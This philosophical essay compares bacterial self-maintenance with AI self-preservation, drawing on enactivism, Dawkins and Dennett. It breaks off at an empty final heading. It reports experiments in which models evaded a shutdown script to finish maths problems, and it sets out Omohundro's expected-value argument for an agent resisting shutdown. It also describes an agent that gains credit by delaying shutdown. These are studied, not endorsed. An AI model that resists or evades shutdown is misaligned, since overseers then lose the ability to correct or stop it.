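# Organism self-maintenance as a means to gene replication, and what this implies for AI self-preservation

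## Background: survival as what an organism is, and survival as a means

Living things keep themselves going, and some AI systems now act in ways that keep them running. A bacterium's membrane holds in the molecules that the cell's chemistry needs, and that chemistry makes the membrane. If the membrane is damaged, the cell has to patch it or its contents leak away and the bacterium ceases to exist. In the AI case, a software agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps) is halfway through a list of maths problems when it learns that its next request will trigger a shutdown script. It finds a way around the script and answers the remaining problems.

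Does the bacterium maintain itself because self-maintenance is part of what a bacterium is, while the agent stays on only as a means to finishing its list? Or does the bacterium, too, survive as a means to copying its genes?

The contrast draws on enactivism, a school of thought in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind that explains minds through the activity of living bodies. Enactivists hold that self-maintenance, the activity by which an organism keeps up the conditions of its own existence, is constitutive, because without it there would be no organism to have any other goal. They build on the ideas of autopoiesis (self-production) and precariousness (a living body runs down unless its own activity sustains it). In their view, an AI that avoids shutdown does so only to serve a goal. The science writer Philip Ball reports a similar contrast in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*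 (2023), a survey of work on biological agency: many theorists regard self-maintenance as an organism's ultimate goal, whereas a robot gets its goal from its designer. The parity argument against the enactivists is that if serving a further end disqualifies an AI's self-preservation as real concern for itself, it disqualifies an organism's too. The closest published precursor is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's thought experiment about a robot that carries a sleeping person safely through the centuries, though Dennett's subject was meaning rather than survival.

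### Genes, bodies and the word "selfish"

The parity argument relies on the gene-centred view of evolution, which explains adaptations by how they helped genes to spread. The biologist George Williams set out this view in 1966, and Richard Dawkins made it famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten, 2022) gives the central reason for it, which is that parents pass genes to their offspring, whereas bodies die in every generation.

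Dawkins distinguished replicators from vehicles. A replicator, such as a gene, is "anything in the universe of which copies are made", a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) takes from Dawkins's second book. A vehicle is a unit, such as a body, that houses replicators and works to preserve and spread them. *Vehicles, Replicators, and Intercellular Movement of Genetic Information* applies the term to single bacterial cells, so the bacterium with the damaged membrane is a vehicle for its DNA.

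A body survives by holding together, whereas a gene survives as a sequence that is copied again and again. The gene as a physical object doesn't last long, because it loses half its substance at every replication, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. Dawkins concluded that adaptations are always for the good of replicators and that bodies merely exhibit those adaptations. *The Selfish Gene* describes bodies as "robot vehicles blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known as genes" (quoted in Yanai and Lercher, 2016, *Forty years of The Selfish Gene are not enough*).

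"Blindly" matters there because "selfish" has misled people. In 1979, the philosopher Mary Midgley protested that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. Dawkins replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) that biologists define the word by effects, not motives. An entity behaves selfishly if it raises its own chances of survival at another's expense, and altruistically if it does the opposite. By that definition, an oak would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than suited it best and so let light through to nearby saplings, whether or not it cared about them.

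Parental care can be explained without appealing to motives. Genes that make mothers look after their young are more likely to be passed on than genes that make mothers neglect them, because the infants who inherit them are more likely to survive. After enough generations, most of the surviving genes are ones that promote care. Membrane repair can be explained in the same way. Cells that patched their membranes lived to divide, and they passed on the genes for doing so.

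A gene can spread without helping the body that carries it. For example, some genes interfere with the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and so get into more than half of them. Ågren and Patten use cases like this to show why biologists sometimes need to look beyond the organism. They also defend talk of what genes "want" as a way of finding hypotheses, provided that biologists then back these with mathematical models. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith think this habit is hard to stop. They have a point, because "the organism survives for the sake of its genes" sounds like a statement about somebody's purpose, and the biology described so far doesn't involve one.

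### Three senses of "instrumental"

When we say that a bacterium survives for its genes, or that an agent stays running for its task, we are calling survival instrumental. We could mean at least three different claims by this, and it is easy to establish one and then assume another without arguing for it.

Self-maintenance is instrumental in the *historical* sense if it exists today because its past effects served some further outcome. Membrane repair qualifies, since bacteria inherit it from ancestors whose repairs helped them leave more copies of their genes. An AI's self-maintenance could qualify too. Suppose developers train an agent by rewarding finished tasks, and the agent finishes more often when it happens to avoid interruptions. Training would then strengthen the avoidance. The agent would later avoid interruptions because doing so had helped it finish tasks during training, whether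 or not it represented the task as a reason.

In the *conditional* sense, which concerns what a system does now, the system maintains itself only as long as this serves a further outcome. A wheat plant maintains its leaves until the grain is filling, then breaks them down, moves their nitrogen into the seed and dies. An agent shows the same pattern if it avoids shutdown until it has delivered its report and then lets anyone switch it off.

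In the *reasoning* sense, an agent represents its survival as a means to a goal and chooses it for that reason. A biological example is a mountaineer who turns back below the summit so that she can try again next year. An AI example would be an agent that writes in its plan that it cannot finish the job if someone switches it off, and then acts on the plan.

Something can be instrumental in one of these senses without being instrumental in the others. Dawkins describes large fish that let small cleaner fish pick parasites from their mouths and then swim away, although the cleaners would make a good meal. Sparing the cleaner benefits the large fish because it can return to the same spot to be cleaned again. The fish need not work this out, so its restraint is instrumental in the historical sense but probably not in the reasoning sense. A mule almost never has offspring, yet its wounds heal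 as a horse's do, so its healing is instrumental in the historical sense without being conditional on reproduction. A newly built machine with no history of threats to its existence could still reason its way to protecting itself.

This matters for the parity argument because the gene-centred view alone shows only that an organism's self-maintenance is instrumental in the historical sense. People who deny that an AI cares about its own survival usually mean instead that it protects itself because it calculates that doing so serves its goal, or that it would stop protecting itself once the job was done. We need separate evidence to determine whether either is also true of organisms.

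### Why an AI with a goal has reason to keep running

The standard argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In a 2008 conference talk on the paper, Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot picks whichever actions are most likely to achieve that goal. If someone unplugs it, it plays no more chess, so that future is very bad by its own measure. It will therefore act to prevent the unplugging, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro calls the result an "instrumental subgoal", which clearly makes it a means in the reasoning sense.

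Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. There are exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few subgoals, including self-preservation, would help an agent achieve a very wide range of final goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) cautions that the argument implies only that a capable system with a goal may have a reason to stay active when doing so helps achieve that goal, not that every AI will protect itself.

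*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) extends Omohundro's argument from machines to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including biological minds, insect hives and bacteria. This does not show parity between organisms and machines, because a bacterium does not compare futures. If its self-maintenance is instrumental at all, it must be so in the historical or the conditional sense, and Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot establishes neither.

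A small calculation makes the AI case exact. Suppose an agent has a task to which it assigns the value V. If it keeps running, the chance that the task gets done is 0.9. If someone switches it off, the chance is 0.2, because somebody else might pick the work up. Staying on is then worth

0.9V − 0.2V = 0.7V.

Once the task is done, it stays done whether or not the agent keeps running. The difference falls to V − V = 0, and the agent has no reason left to avoid the switch, because its survival was valuable only for completing the task.

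The result depends on the numbers. If a better system is ready to take over, with a 0.95 chance of success, staying on is worth 0.9V − 0.95V, or −0.05V, so the agent does better by letting it take over. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a general version of this, which Thorstad sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it does not mind tampering with its shutdown button as such. The agent will then reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers what follows a press.

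If the agent also places a value W on doing as people ask, it will resist a shutdown request only when 0.7V is greater than W. Thorstad's main objection to the standard argument is that survival may help with one goal and conflict with another, so nobody can predict what an agent will do without knowing all its goals and their weights. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion by considering agents with randomly selected desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Gallow finds biases toward certain choices but no guarantees. It replies that a goal which takes time to achieve suffers by definition if the agent stops too early. Both can be right, because Gallow asks what an arbitrary agent would tend to choose, while the reply assumes an agent that already has a goal that takes time to achieve.

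It also matters whether the goal can be completed. The agent in the calculation could finish, but a robot whose goal is to win as many games of chess as possible always has a reason to stay on. From the outside, it might look just like a system that maintains itself for no further reason. We therefore learn little about whether a system's persistence is conditional by watching it persist. We have to see what happens when its goal is complete or out of reach.

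Tests on real models fit the task-based explanation fairly well, though they are hard to interpret. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models the maths problems from the opening example and told them partway through that the next request would run a shutdown script. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got past the script and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. This is not very surprising, since the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. A plain instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling the models that shutdown took priority over any other instruction cut Grok 4's rate to 2%.

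Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to shut down, and also when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. The calculation would predict the second result. But clearer instructions worked just as well, so some of the original resistance was probably confusion about which order to follow.

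*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way an AI's self-preservation might also stop being a mere means. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, which makes each step toward shutdown useful. An agent that confuses the usefulness of a step with the reward for shutting down will credit itself for every step. It can then collect more credit by taking steps without ever shutting down, so it stays on. The paper describes this as treating self-preservation as an end, which may overstate the case, since the agent is still staying on for the credit.

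## The enactivist position: an organism's survival is not a means to a further goal

Enactivists think that a bacterium repairs its membrane to keep itself going, and that keeping itself going serves no further goal. By contrast, an agent that stays on because it earns credit for that does so for the sake of the credit. A bacterium that stopped maintaining itself would soon cease to exist, whereas the chess robot could lose its goal, stop resisting being unplugged and still be the same robot.

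A cell has to keep maintaining itself to remain a cell, which is close to a plain fact of chemistry. Enactivists also hold that, because of this, some things are good or bad for the cell. That claim is much more contentious, since a campfire also has to keep burning to remain a fire, and few people think that anything is good or bad for the fire. Getting from the chemistry to the claim about good and bad took several attempts.

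### Jonas on metabolism

The philosopher Hans Jonas attempted an early version of this position in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone lasts by keeping the same matter, whereas a bacterium has to constantly rebuild itself from material in its surroundings, so its matter changes while its pattern of activity continues. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom" because the organism is free of any particular molecules but always needs to take in new ones.

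In *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011), Evan Thompson, one of the philosophers who developed enactivism, draws three points from Jonas's account. First, an organism is a self in the thin sense that it exists through its own activity. Second, it exists in conditions that could end it. Third, because it has to keep renewing itself, some events favour its continued existence and others don't.

Jonas went further and ascribed to every organism an "absolute interest" in its own being and continuation, as Thompson reports in *Life and mind* (2004). The phrase suggests that even a bacterium feels something, and Jonas was willing to say that inner life began with life itself. Thompson, however, thinks subjective experience probably needs a nervous system, so on his view a bacterium can have a concern for its own existence without feeling concerned.

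Metabolism as Jonas describes it doesn't quite distinguish organisms from other things, because a wave also keeps its shape while water passes through it. Jonas's answer was that a wave is only the movements of the water, whereas an organism is a new kind of thing. Thompson rejects this, partly because waves and soap bubbles are also organised wholes, and partly because Jonas's view would make the origin of life a mystery. So an enactivist still has to explain what a bacterium does differently from a wave.

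### Self-production, and Varela's change of mind

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela offered an answer in the 1970s with the theory of autopoiesis. A system is autopoietic if it has a boundary containing a network of chemical reactions that produces and regenerates both itself and the boundary. The bacterium qualifies, but a soap bubble does not, because nothing inside the bubble makes its film.

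Maturana and Varela did not think that any purpose followed from this. They called living things machines, meaning systems whose workings depend on how their parts relate, and described them as "purposeless systems". Varela held this view for more than twenty years. In June 1999, when Thompson asked him by email whether he still rejected teleology (explanation by purposes), he was "still quite suspicious" of it. By December he had come to think that purposes do belong to living things, as part of what they do rather than something added from outside.

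Varela and Andreas Weber set out the new position in a 2002 essay. They started from Immanuel Kant's idea that an organism is a "natural purpose" because it organises itself. Kant thought that we have to judge organisms this way but cannot establish it as a fact about nature. Weber and Varela argued that autopoiesis gives the idea a basis in nature. A thing that produces itself responds to its surroundings according to how they affect its own continuation, and they took this to be all that a natural purpose requires.

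They also appealed to experience, arguing that we know from our own case what it is to want to go on existing, and that we recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a repellent. This is the weaker argument, because people readily see striving where there is none, as when a storm seems to chase a boat. We would need an independent reason to trust the impression about bacteria.

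Thompson thinks that Varela's early and late views can both be right. A description of self-production includes reactions and membranes but no purposes. Purposes arise only when an actual organism deals with its surroundings.

### Why sugar counts as food

A rod-shaped bacterium swims through water that contains more sucrose at one end than at the other. It moves by rotating its flagella, filaments that stick out through the membrane. They propel the cell forward when they rotate in coordination; otherwise, it tumbles at random. The cell detects changes in the sucrose level as it moves. It keeps its direction as long as the level is rising or holding steady. If the level falls, it tumbles until it happens to point in a direction where the level rises again. This is enough to take the bacterium a long way up the gradient, even though it has no map of where the sugar is.

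According to Thompson, the sucrose is food for this bacterium because the bacterium's metabolism can use it to keep the bacterium going. Nothing in the molecule itself makes it food, since a cell without the enzymes to break sucrose down would get nothing from it. Varela described an organism's world as having a "surplus of significance" over the physics and chemistry of the same place, and food is the simplest example.

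This explains why sucrose is food but not why more of it is better. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out this gap in 2005. A network either is producing itself or isn't, with no degrees in between. Suppose that a cell's stock of working parts grows by 5% a minute at the sugary end of the water and shrinks by 5% a minute at the low-sugar end. After 14 minutes at the low-sugar end, less than half of the stock would be left, and eventually the cell would fail. Until then, it would be producing itself at either end. We therefore can't use autopoiesis alone to say that the low-sugar end is worse for the cell until the cell is dead.

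Di Paolo's solution was to add adaptivity, a system's capacity to register whether its condition is improving or worsening and to regulate itself accordingly. The bacterium registers the fall in sucrose and tumbles long before it starves. Thompson compares the bacterium with tiny artificial sacs that produce their own membrane and repair it when it ruptures. These sacs are autopoietic in a minimal sense, but they have no metabolism and cannot adjust to their surroundings. Thompson concludes that living requires both autopoiesis and adaptivity.

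The swimming bacterium registers a trend in sugar concentration, not in its own condition, and the two go together only as long as the sugar feeds it. If a useless molecule fitted the same receptors, the cell would presumably swim toward that too. An enactivist can reply that the bacterium would then be making a mistake, which is possible only because there is a standard its swimming fails to meet. But that standard would have to come from the rest of the metabolism, since the swimming rule itself would be working perfectly.

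### Precariousness and having something at stake

Di Paolo also supplied the idea of precariousness. A process is precarious if it cannot keep going outside the network it belongs to, even when the physical conditions are otherwise equivalent. If we break the bacterium open in the same sugary water, its contents drift apart and the reactions run down. Thompson also gives the example of an ant, which eventually dies if taken out of its colony. A clock's gear is not precarious, because it is still a gear outside the clock.

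Enactivists think that the bacterium has something at stake because it is precarious. Its processes run down without its own activity, so what it does affects whether it continues to exist. If it were indestructible, sugar would make no difference to its survival, and so would not be good for it. Di Paolo adds that precariousness is not a flaw in life, because something that could not run down would not be alive.

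Enactivists claim that the bacterium could cease to exist, that its own activity prevents this, and that it adjusts that activity as its prospects change. Precariousness alone would not distinguish the bacterium from a campfire, which could also cease to exist.

### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turned these ideas into three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent. They argue that even very simple precursors of cells can provide a model case.

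*Individuality* means that the system defines itself as distinct from its surroundings. The bacterium does this by producing its membrane. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) explains why the system has to draw this boundary itself. If an outside agent had to draw it, another agent would have to draw the boundary around that one, and so on without end.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of its own activity. The bacterium and the water push on each other, but only the bacterium adjusts how the two interact. Thompson compares this to a bird that steers as it glides, although the wind supplies most of the force. A system can also benefit from activity without being its source. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a nurse whose work serves a hospital patient's needs.

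*Normativity* means that the system regulates its activity by norms. In the enactivist account, these norms come from what the system needs to continue. For the bacterium, sugar that feeds the metabolism is good and a poison that degrades the membrane is bad, whatever an observer prefers.

Barandiaran and Almendros tie norms to habits as well as metabolism. A person's habits support one another and form an identity that the person acts to preserve. Somebody who identifies as a philosopher, for example, may struggle over a sentence for reasons unrelated to nutrition. This makes the position more plausible for humans, who care about more than staying alive. It also means that an enactivist can't deny that an AI has norms of its own solely because it has no metabolism.

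### An objection from inside the tradition

In *Living Systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) accept that organisms produce themselves but deny that this gives them purposes. They compare enactivism with the theory as Maturana continued to develop it, and side with Maturana.

Both camps accept that how the bacterium moves depends on what it senses, and that what it senses depends on how it moves, so the bacterium and its surroundings form a loop. Thompson agrees that this loop has no natural starting point. Villalobos and Ward compare it to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, has no beginning and doesn't point anywhere. If the bacterium's activity is circular, nothing in the circle itself directs it at the sugar. It looks directed to us because we observe it from the part of the loop that we call the environment. Maturana even claimed that the environment "exists only for an observer".

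Enactivists may answer that the bacterium's body connects it with some features of the world and not others. Villalobos and Ward reply that the same is true of a candle flame. The flame needs oxygen to keep burning and makes no use of argon, yet we don't conclude that it values oxygen. It doesn't help to add that organisms, unlike machines, determine their own behaviour, because for Maturana the structure of every physical system determines how it responds. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers a response, but the recorder's structure determines what the response is. Villalobos and Ward allow that a circular organisation and a selective connection with the world might together produce purposes, but they think enactivists still have to explain why.

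Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but deliberately leave it out. This is a large omission, because the best enactivist answer relies on it, and Di Paolo and Thompson had both published the necessary arguments by 2011. When sugar runs low, the bacterium keeps tumbling until it is heading somewhere better, whereas a flame that is low on oxygen shrinks without doing anything that would tend to bring it more. Thompson makes the same distinction between organisms and soap bubbles, which hold together but do not regulate their interactions with their surroundings by any norm. Adaptivity also gives the circle a direction, since the bacterium changes course in ways that tend to keep the circle going.

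That excludes the candle, but a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger when its battery is low would pass the same test. To exclude it too, the enactivist has to appeal again to self-production. The bacterium's regulation protects the processes that produce the parts doing the regulating, whereas the vacuum cleaner's parts do not fall apart when its battery is flat. This is a reason to require both self-production and adaptivity, and it provides part of the explanation that Villalobos and Ward asked for. It might not satisfy Maturana, who could describe the tumbling as one more structural change and "better" as an observer's word for whatever tends to precede survival. The enactivist has shown that bacteria differ from flames and vacuum cleaners in a way that makes it useful to talk of purposes, but it is harder to settle whether bacteria really have them.

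*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises a similar worry about observers in the context of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. It argues that whether something counts as an agent, even by a definition based largely on the 2009 conditions, depends on choices such as where we draw its boundary. This is not much of a problem for the bacterium, because even if we treated the cell and its puddle as one system, the chemistry would still be different on the two sides of the membrane. It is much less obvious where to draw the boundary of an AI.

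### What AI is supposed to lack

People who contrast AI with organisms tend to claim both that an AI's survival serves a goal beyond itself and that an AI does not produce the body or hardware it runs on. Either claim can be true without the other. A mining robot that smelted metal, made its own chips and replaced its own worn parts, all in order to dig up more ore, would produce its own body, but its survival would serve a further goal. A program on rented servers whose only goal was to keep running would make none of its hardware, but its survival would serve no further goal.

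The parity argument addresses only the claim about goals. Even if every organism survives for the sake of its genes, bacteria still build their own membranes, while language models do not build their own chips.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that people build and maintain a language model, and that it is hard to say whether the system is the input text, the trained network that transforms it or the chips underneath. It makes no difference to the chips what they process, or whether they process anything. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, contrasts computers with cells. A cell's DNA specifies the enzymes that the cell needs to read and copy that DNA. For a computer to work like that, its program would have to build the machine that runs it. Engineers deliberately keep program and machine separate so that one machine can run many programs.

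In response to the idea that a data centre's energy consumption is a metabolism, Bekkers and Ciaunica argue in *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) that the energy powers a support system, while the AI model is a pattern that people have imposed on the silicon. Hardware that loses power stops executing instructions but remains intact, whereas an organism's body begins to decay when its metabolism stops, because metabolism maintains the body's structure. The contrast has exceptions, since some bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for years and then revive, but it holds for an ordinary living cell and a server.

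Bekkers and Ciaunica make this part of a view they call Biological Idealism, which holds that experience is fundamental to reality and that a metabolising body is how a separate subject appears from the outside. We can accept what they say about power cuts and decay without accepting idealism, and Barandiaran and Almendros make much the same point about hardware without it. But Bekkers and Ciaunica do rely on idealism when they conclude that the probability of a conscious AI is about zero and that it is permissible to unplug an AI that begs for its life.

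Enactivists would count a silicon system as an organism if it really produced itself, though they would call it a new form of life and not a machine. They insist that it could not start from ready-made parts. This may be too strict, because animals also take in vitamins that they cannot make. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) grants that language models exist as files whose boundaries the models did not build, but it warns against assuming that a self-replicator must build itself entirely from scratch. Perhaps self-production comes in degrees, in which case today's models have very little of it.

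How much this counts against AI depends on the version of enactivism. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, which ties autonomy to metabolism, from a softer one that would accept synthetic forms of self-maintenance. *OpenLife* (2026), which aims to create artificial life out of language-model agents, takes the softer view. It requires only that an agent's own activity contribute to its continued existence, so an agent that earned the money for its own server bills might qualify.

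Adding a body or a way to die would not satisfy the stricter side. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a robot body could help to connect words with things, but probably could not replace feelings that come from an organism's own values. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) considers an agent on a public blockchain whose identity is a cryptographic key. Its designers can wire in a condition under which it halts, but this does not give the agent a norm of its own, because the agent does not produce the organisation that the condition protects.

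The claim about goals has a different basis, which for AI is the reasoning about the chess robot. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes the same argument about any system with long-term goals. Jaeger defends the contrast Ball reported between organisms and robots. Even when an AI learns from data, Jaeger argues, its goals come from whoever wrote the objective or chose the data, whereas nobody gave an organism the goal of staying alive. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends this to standards of success. When a model labels pictures, people supply the labels that determine whether it is right, and language models also depend on outside signals to evaluate their output. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models can often find their own errors when asked, but they don't think this shows concern for success, since people defined the training objective.

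Barandiaran and Almendros also describe language models as fundamentally reactive, because they wait for a prompt. This part of the case is getting weaker because, as *Against Coercion* points out, engineers chose to build passive systems and are now building ones that start their own actions. An agent that gets around a shutdown script partway through its work is already doing more than waiting for a prompt.

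*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) sides with Nasuto and Bishop, who warn against inferring from complicated behaviour that such agents have anything at stake. They argue that computation gives a system no interest in its own existence. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses a pattern of activity inside a language model that appears in situations the model has learned to associate with desperation, such as failing a coding test. On the organism-based views it describes, this is not real desperation, because failing the test does not threaten the model's existence. But developers could arrange to delete a model that failed, and the threat would then be real. The enactivist would then have to argue instead that the model does not maintain itself, which is the earlier claim about hardware.

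Whether organisms and AI differ in their goals depends on what "instrumental" means. In the reasoning sense, survival is instrumental if the organism chooses it as a means to something else, and enactivists are clearly right that a bacterium makes no such choice. In the conditional sense, survival is instrumental if the organism gives up maintaining itself once doing so has served some further outcome. The enactivist position then requires that organisms don't do this, and only biological evidence can settle whether they do.

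The historical sense is more awkward for Bekkers and Ciaunica. They regard an AI's goal as imposed because its drive toward that goal is "a property of its training history and architecture". An organism's drive to survive also has a history, in natural selection. Enactivists usually reply that an organism's norms come from what it is doing now, however it came to be that way. Thompson and Dennett disagree about this, and some philosophers define biological functions by present self-maintenance for similar reasons. But if a history of selection does not make an organism's goal external, Bekkers and Ciaunica need more than a history of training to show that an AI's goal is external.

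Jaeger claims that every organism's primary goal is to stay alive, but acknowledges in a footnote that some organisms sacrifice themselves for offspring, relatives or other members of their species. Jaeger treats these cases as exceptions and explains most of them by inclusive fitness, a measure of reproductive success that also counts an individual's effects on its relatives. The paper does not explain how staying alive can be the primary goal of an organism that dies for its offspring.

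## The parity position: organisms too are built to serve something else

A defender of parity would reverse Jaeger's order of priority and argue that bodies stay alive because staying alive has helped genes to spread. On this view, an organism that dies for its offspring is not much of an exception.

Dennett gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). His argument is about what thoughts mean, so we need to see how it works for meaning before asking whether it also works for survival.

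### Meaning that comes from somebody else

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A belief that it is raining is about the weather. An encyclopedia is also about things, but only because people wrote it and use it to look things up, so its intentionality is *derived*. Many philosophers hold that human thoughts have *original* intentionality, which doesn't come from anything else.

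It doesn't seem to matter if we put the encyclopedia on a computer that answers typed questions, or if we give a computer a goal such as winning at chess. The computer is still a tool, and what its states are about seems to depend on us. Dennett thought this was a persuasive theme rather than an argument, and attacked it with a much simpler machine.

A vending machine in the United States accepts quarters. When it accepts a coin, it goes into a state that loosely means "this is a quarter". If a worthless metal disc puts it into that state, it has made a mistake. Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama, which from 1966 to 1984 minted quarter-balboa coins that vending machines couldn't tell from US quarters. The same state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and accepting a US quarter is the mistake.

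Nothing inside the machine has changed. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, then it correctly identifies even the first one it accepts. If the machine got to Panama by accident, its first acceptance there means nothing, because nobody has yet chosen it to detect quarter-balboas.

Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske could accept all this about a vending machine, but they thought people were different. Suppose Jones, without knowing it, lands on a planet with animals that look just like horses but belong to another species, sees one and thinks "horse". These philosophers would insist there is a fact about whether Jones is mistaken, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thought Jones was just a more complicated vending machine in this respect.

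### The robot that carries you to 2401

Suppose you want to experience the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than 400 years. Your children will die well before then, and you can't rely on your later descendants to take an interest in the capsule.

You could house the capsule in a fixed installation with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if somebody built a freeway through the site. Or you could put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for energy. Dennett points out that these are roughly the strategies of plants and animals. In his thought experiment, you choose the robot.

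Since you will be unconscious, the robot will have to make its own plans as circumstances change. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete with their robots for fuel and lubricants, and decide when an alliance is worth the risk. For this it will need to monitor its internal states, and it will be able to tell people how it interprets them. Dennett expects that it would do well in a Turing test.

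The robot will also form goals of its own. It will derive them from its ultimate goal of preserving you, but they could lead it into projects that last a century, some of which may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade yours to abandon its mission for a different cause, and yours might even destroy itself.

Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality has to deny that this robot really plans and decides. On that view, its states have meaning only because you built it to protect you. Dennett replies that, by the same reasoning, our own thoughts have only derived meaning, because we exist to preserve our genes. Dawkins had described bodies as survival machines for genes, which cannot act quickly or knowledgeably on their own behalf.

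We could respond by accepting that human thoughts have derived meaning, or by dropping the rule that meaning is second-rate if it comes from something else. Dennett does some of both, holding that our intentionality is derived but real.

He also concedes that what we see as our interests may differ from what helps our genes replicate. We wouldn't exist if our ancestors' bodies hadn't preserved genes, but we can ignore that goal and choose another, as a couple do when they decide not to have children so that they can tour with a string quartet. The argument is about where our purposes came from, so it doesn't imply that the couple are secretly trying to copy their genes.

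### An engineer with no foresight

Dennett raises two difficulties for his own comparison. The first is that genes have purposes only metaphorically, and it would be odd if real meaning came from metaphorical meaning. The second is that a conscious engineer designed the robot, whereas nobody designed organisms.

Dennett answers the difficulty about genes by distinguishing the designer from the beneficiary. In the robot story you are both, but in biology natural selection carries out the design process and genes, which "could not be more stupid", merely benefit from it. He therefore traces our intentionality to natural selection rather than to the genes.

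On foresight, he argues that selection can favour something for a reason even though nothing in the process represents that reason. Hearts spread because they pump blood well, not because they beat with a pleasant rhythm. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest because this removes competitors for its adoptive parents' attention, although the chick surely has no inkling of this. Some enzymes that handle amino acids correct their own errors, so they make an error only about once in 3,000 times. An enzyme can't recognise an error as an error, but the correcting machinery evolved because it removed errors.

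In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), a reply to two critics, Dennett adds that selection and human engineers differ only in degree. Some engineers are brilliant, but others adopt whatever solution occurs to them, which may not be the right one. Selection, likewise, can only sort the variants that happen to turn up, and it looks cleverer than it is because the failures have disappeared.

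This is a good answer to the worry about foresight, since a reason can explain why something exists without anyone having had it in mind. But it doesn't show that we serve our genes in quite the same way the robot serves you. You want to wake up in 2401 and lose something if the robot fails, but a gene that dies out had no wishes to frustrate. So in Dennett's argument, organisms can serve their genes only in the historical sense.

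Dennett also thinks biological purposes are less definite than this slogan suggests. The panda's "thumb" is a wrist bone that selection reshaped for use as a thumb. Dennett thinks we do well to treat it as a thumb, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it is really a thumb or a wrist bone. Even with artefacts, he prefers to judge a thing's purpose by what it does well instead of what its maker intended, because someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may end up with a useless watch that is a superb paperweight.

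Enactivists could use this against the parity argument. If we judge a bacterium by what it does well, we could say that it is for staying alive, since it is extremely good at that. But it is also extremely good at dividing, and we can't use Dennett's method to determine whether it stays alive in order to divide or divides in order to stay alive. Dennett might say that there is no fact about it.

Dretske tried to draw a different line. He thought an artefact could acquire original intentionality, but not have it when it was created. The functions engineers gave a robot would be assigned ones, but once the robot had learned from its surroundings, some of its states could have a meaning of their own. Dennett borrows Fodor's objection that any point at which we say the learning is over and the meaning is fixed would be arbitrary. He adds that a species also "learns" by trial and error over many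 generations, so if learning can make a robot's states mean something in their own right, selection could do the same for an inborn reflex. Dretske would instead group an inborn reflex with a factory setting. Neither view puts all organisms on one side of the line and all artefacts on the other.

### The reception, and a later change of mind

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalls being "dumfounded" that most philosophers dismissed or ignored the idea as too radical. He thought no one disputed that bodies are products of a process that tracks the "interests" of genes, and that people disagreed only about how much this matters. He blamed a "naive anti-Darwinism" in the humanities and decided to write *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* to correct it.

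I would not expect better biology to settle the matter, though.

A philosopher can accept everything Dennett says about genes and still deny that the origin of a thought determines what it means now. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about how much the origin matters, a dispute Dennett mentions in passing.

Dennett later changed his mind about neurons. In Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), he described them as competing to stay active and influential, though he still thought the control of behaviour was computational. According to Conscious Entities' *Dennett recants* (2017), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon and others then convinced him that having a metabolism and a life cycle matters to how neurons work.

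New Savanna's *Has Dennett undercut his own position* (2015) quotes Dennett's summary of Deacon's complaint that computers are "parasitical" because they depend on a user for their energy, upkeep, interpretation and reason for existing. The survival-machine argument mainly addresses the last of these. An organism may owe its existence to what its ancestors did for their genes, but it still finds its own food and repairs itself. Dennett could therefore agree with enactivists about metabolism without giving up his argument about where purposes come from.

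### From meaning to survival

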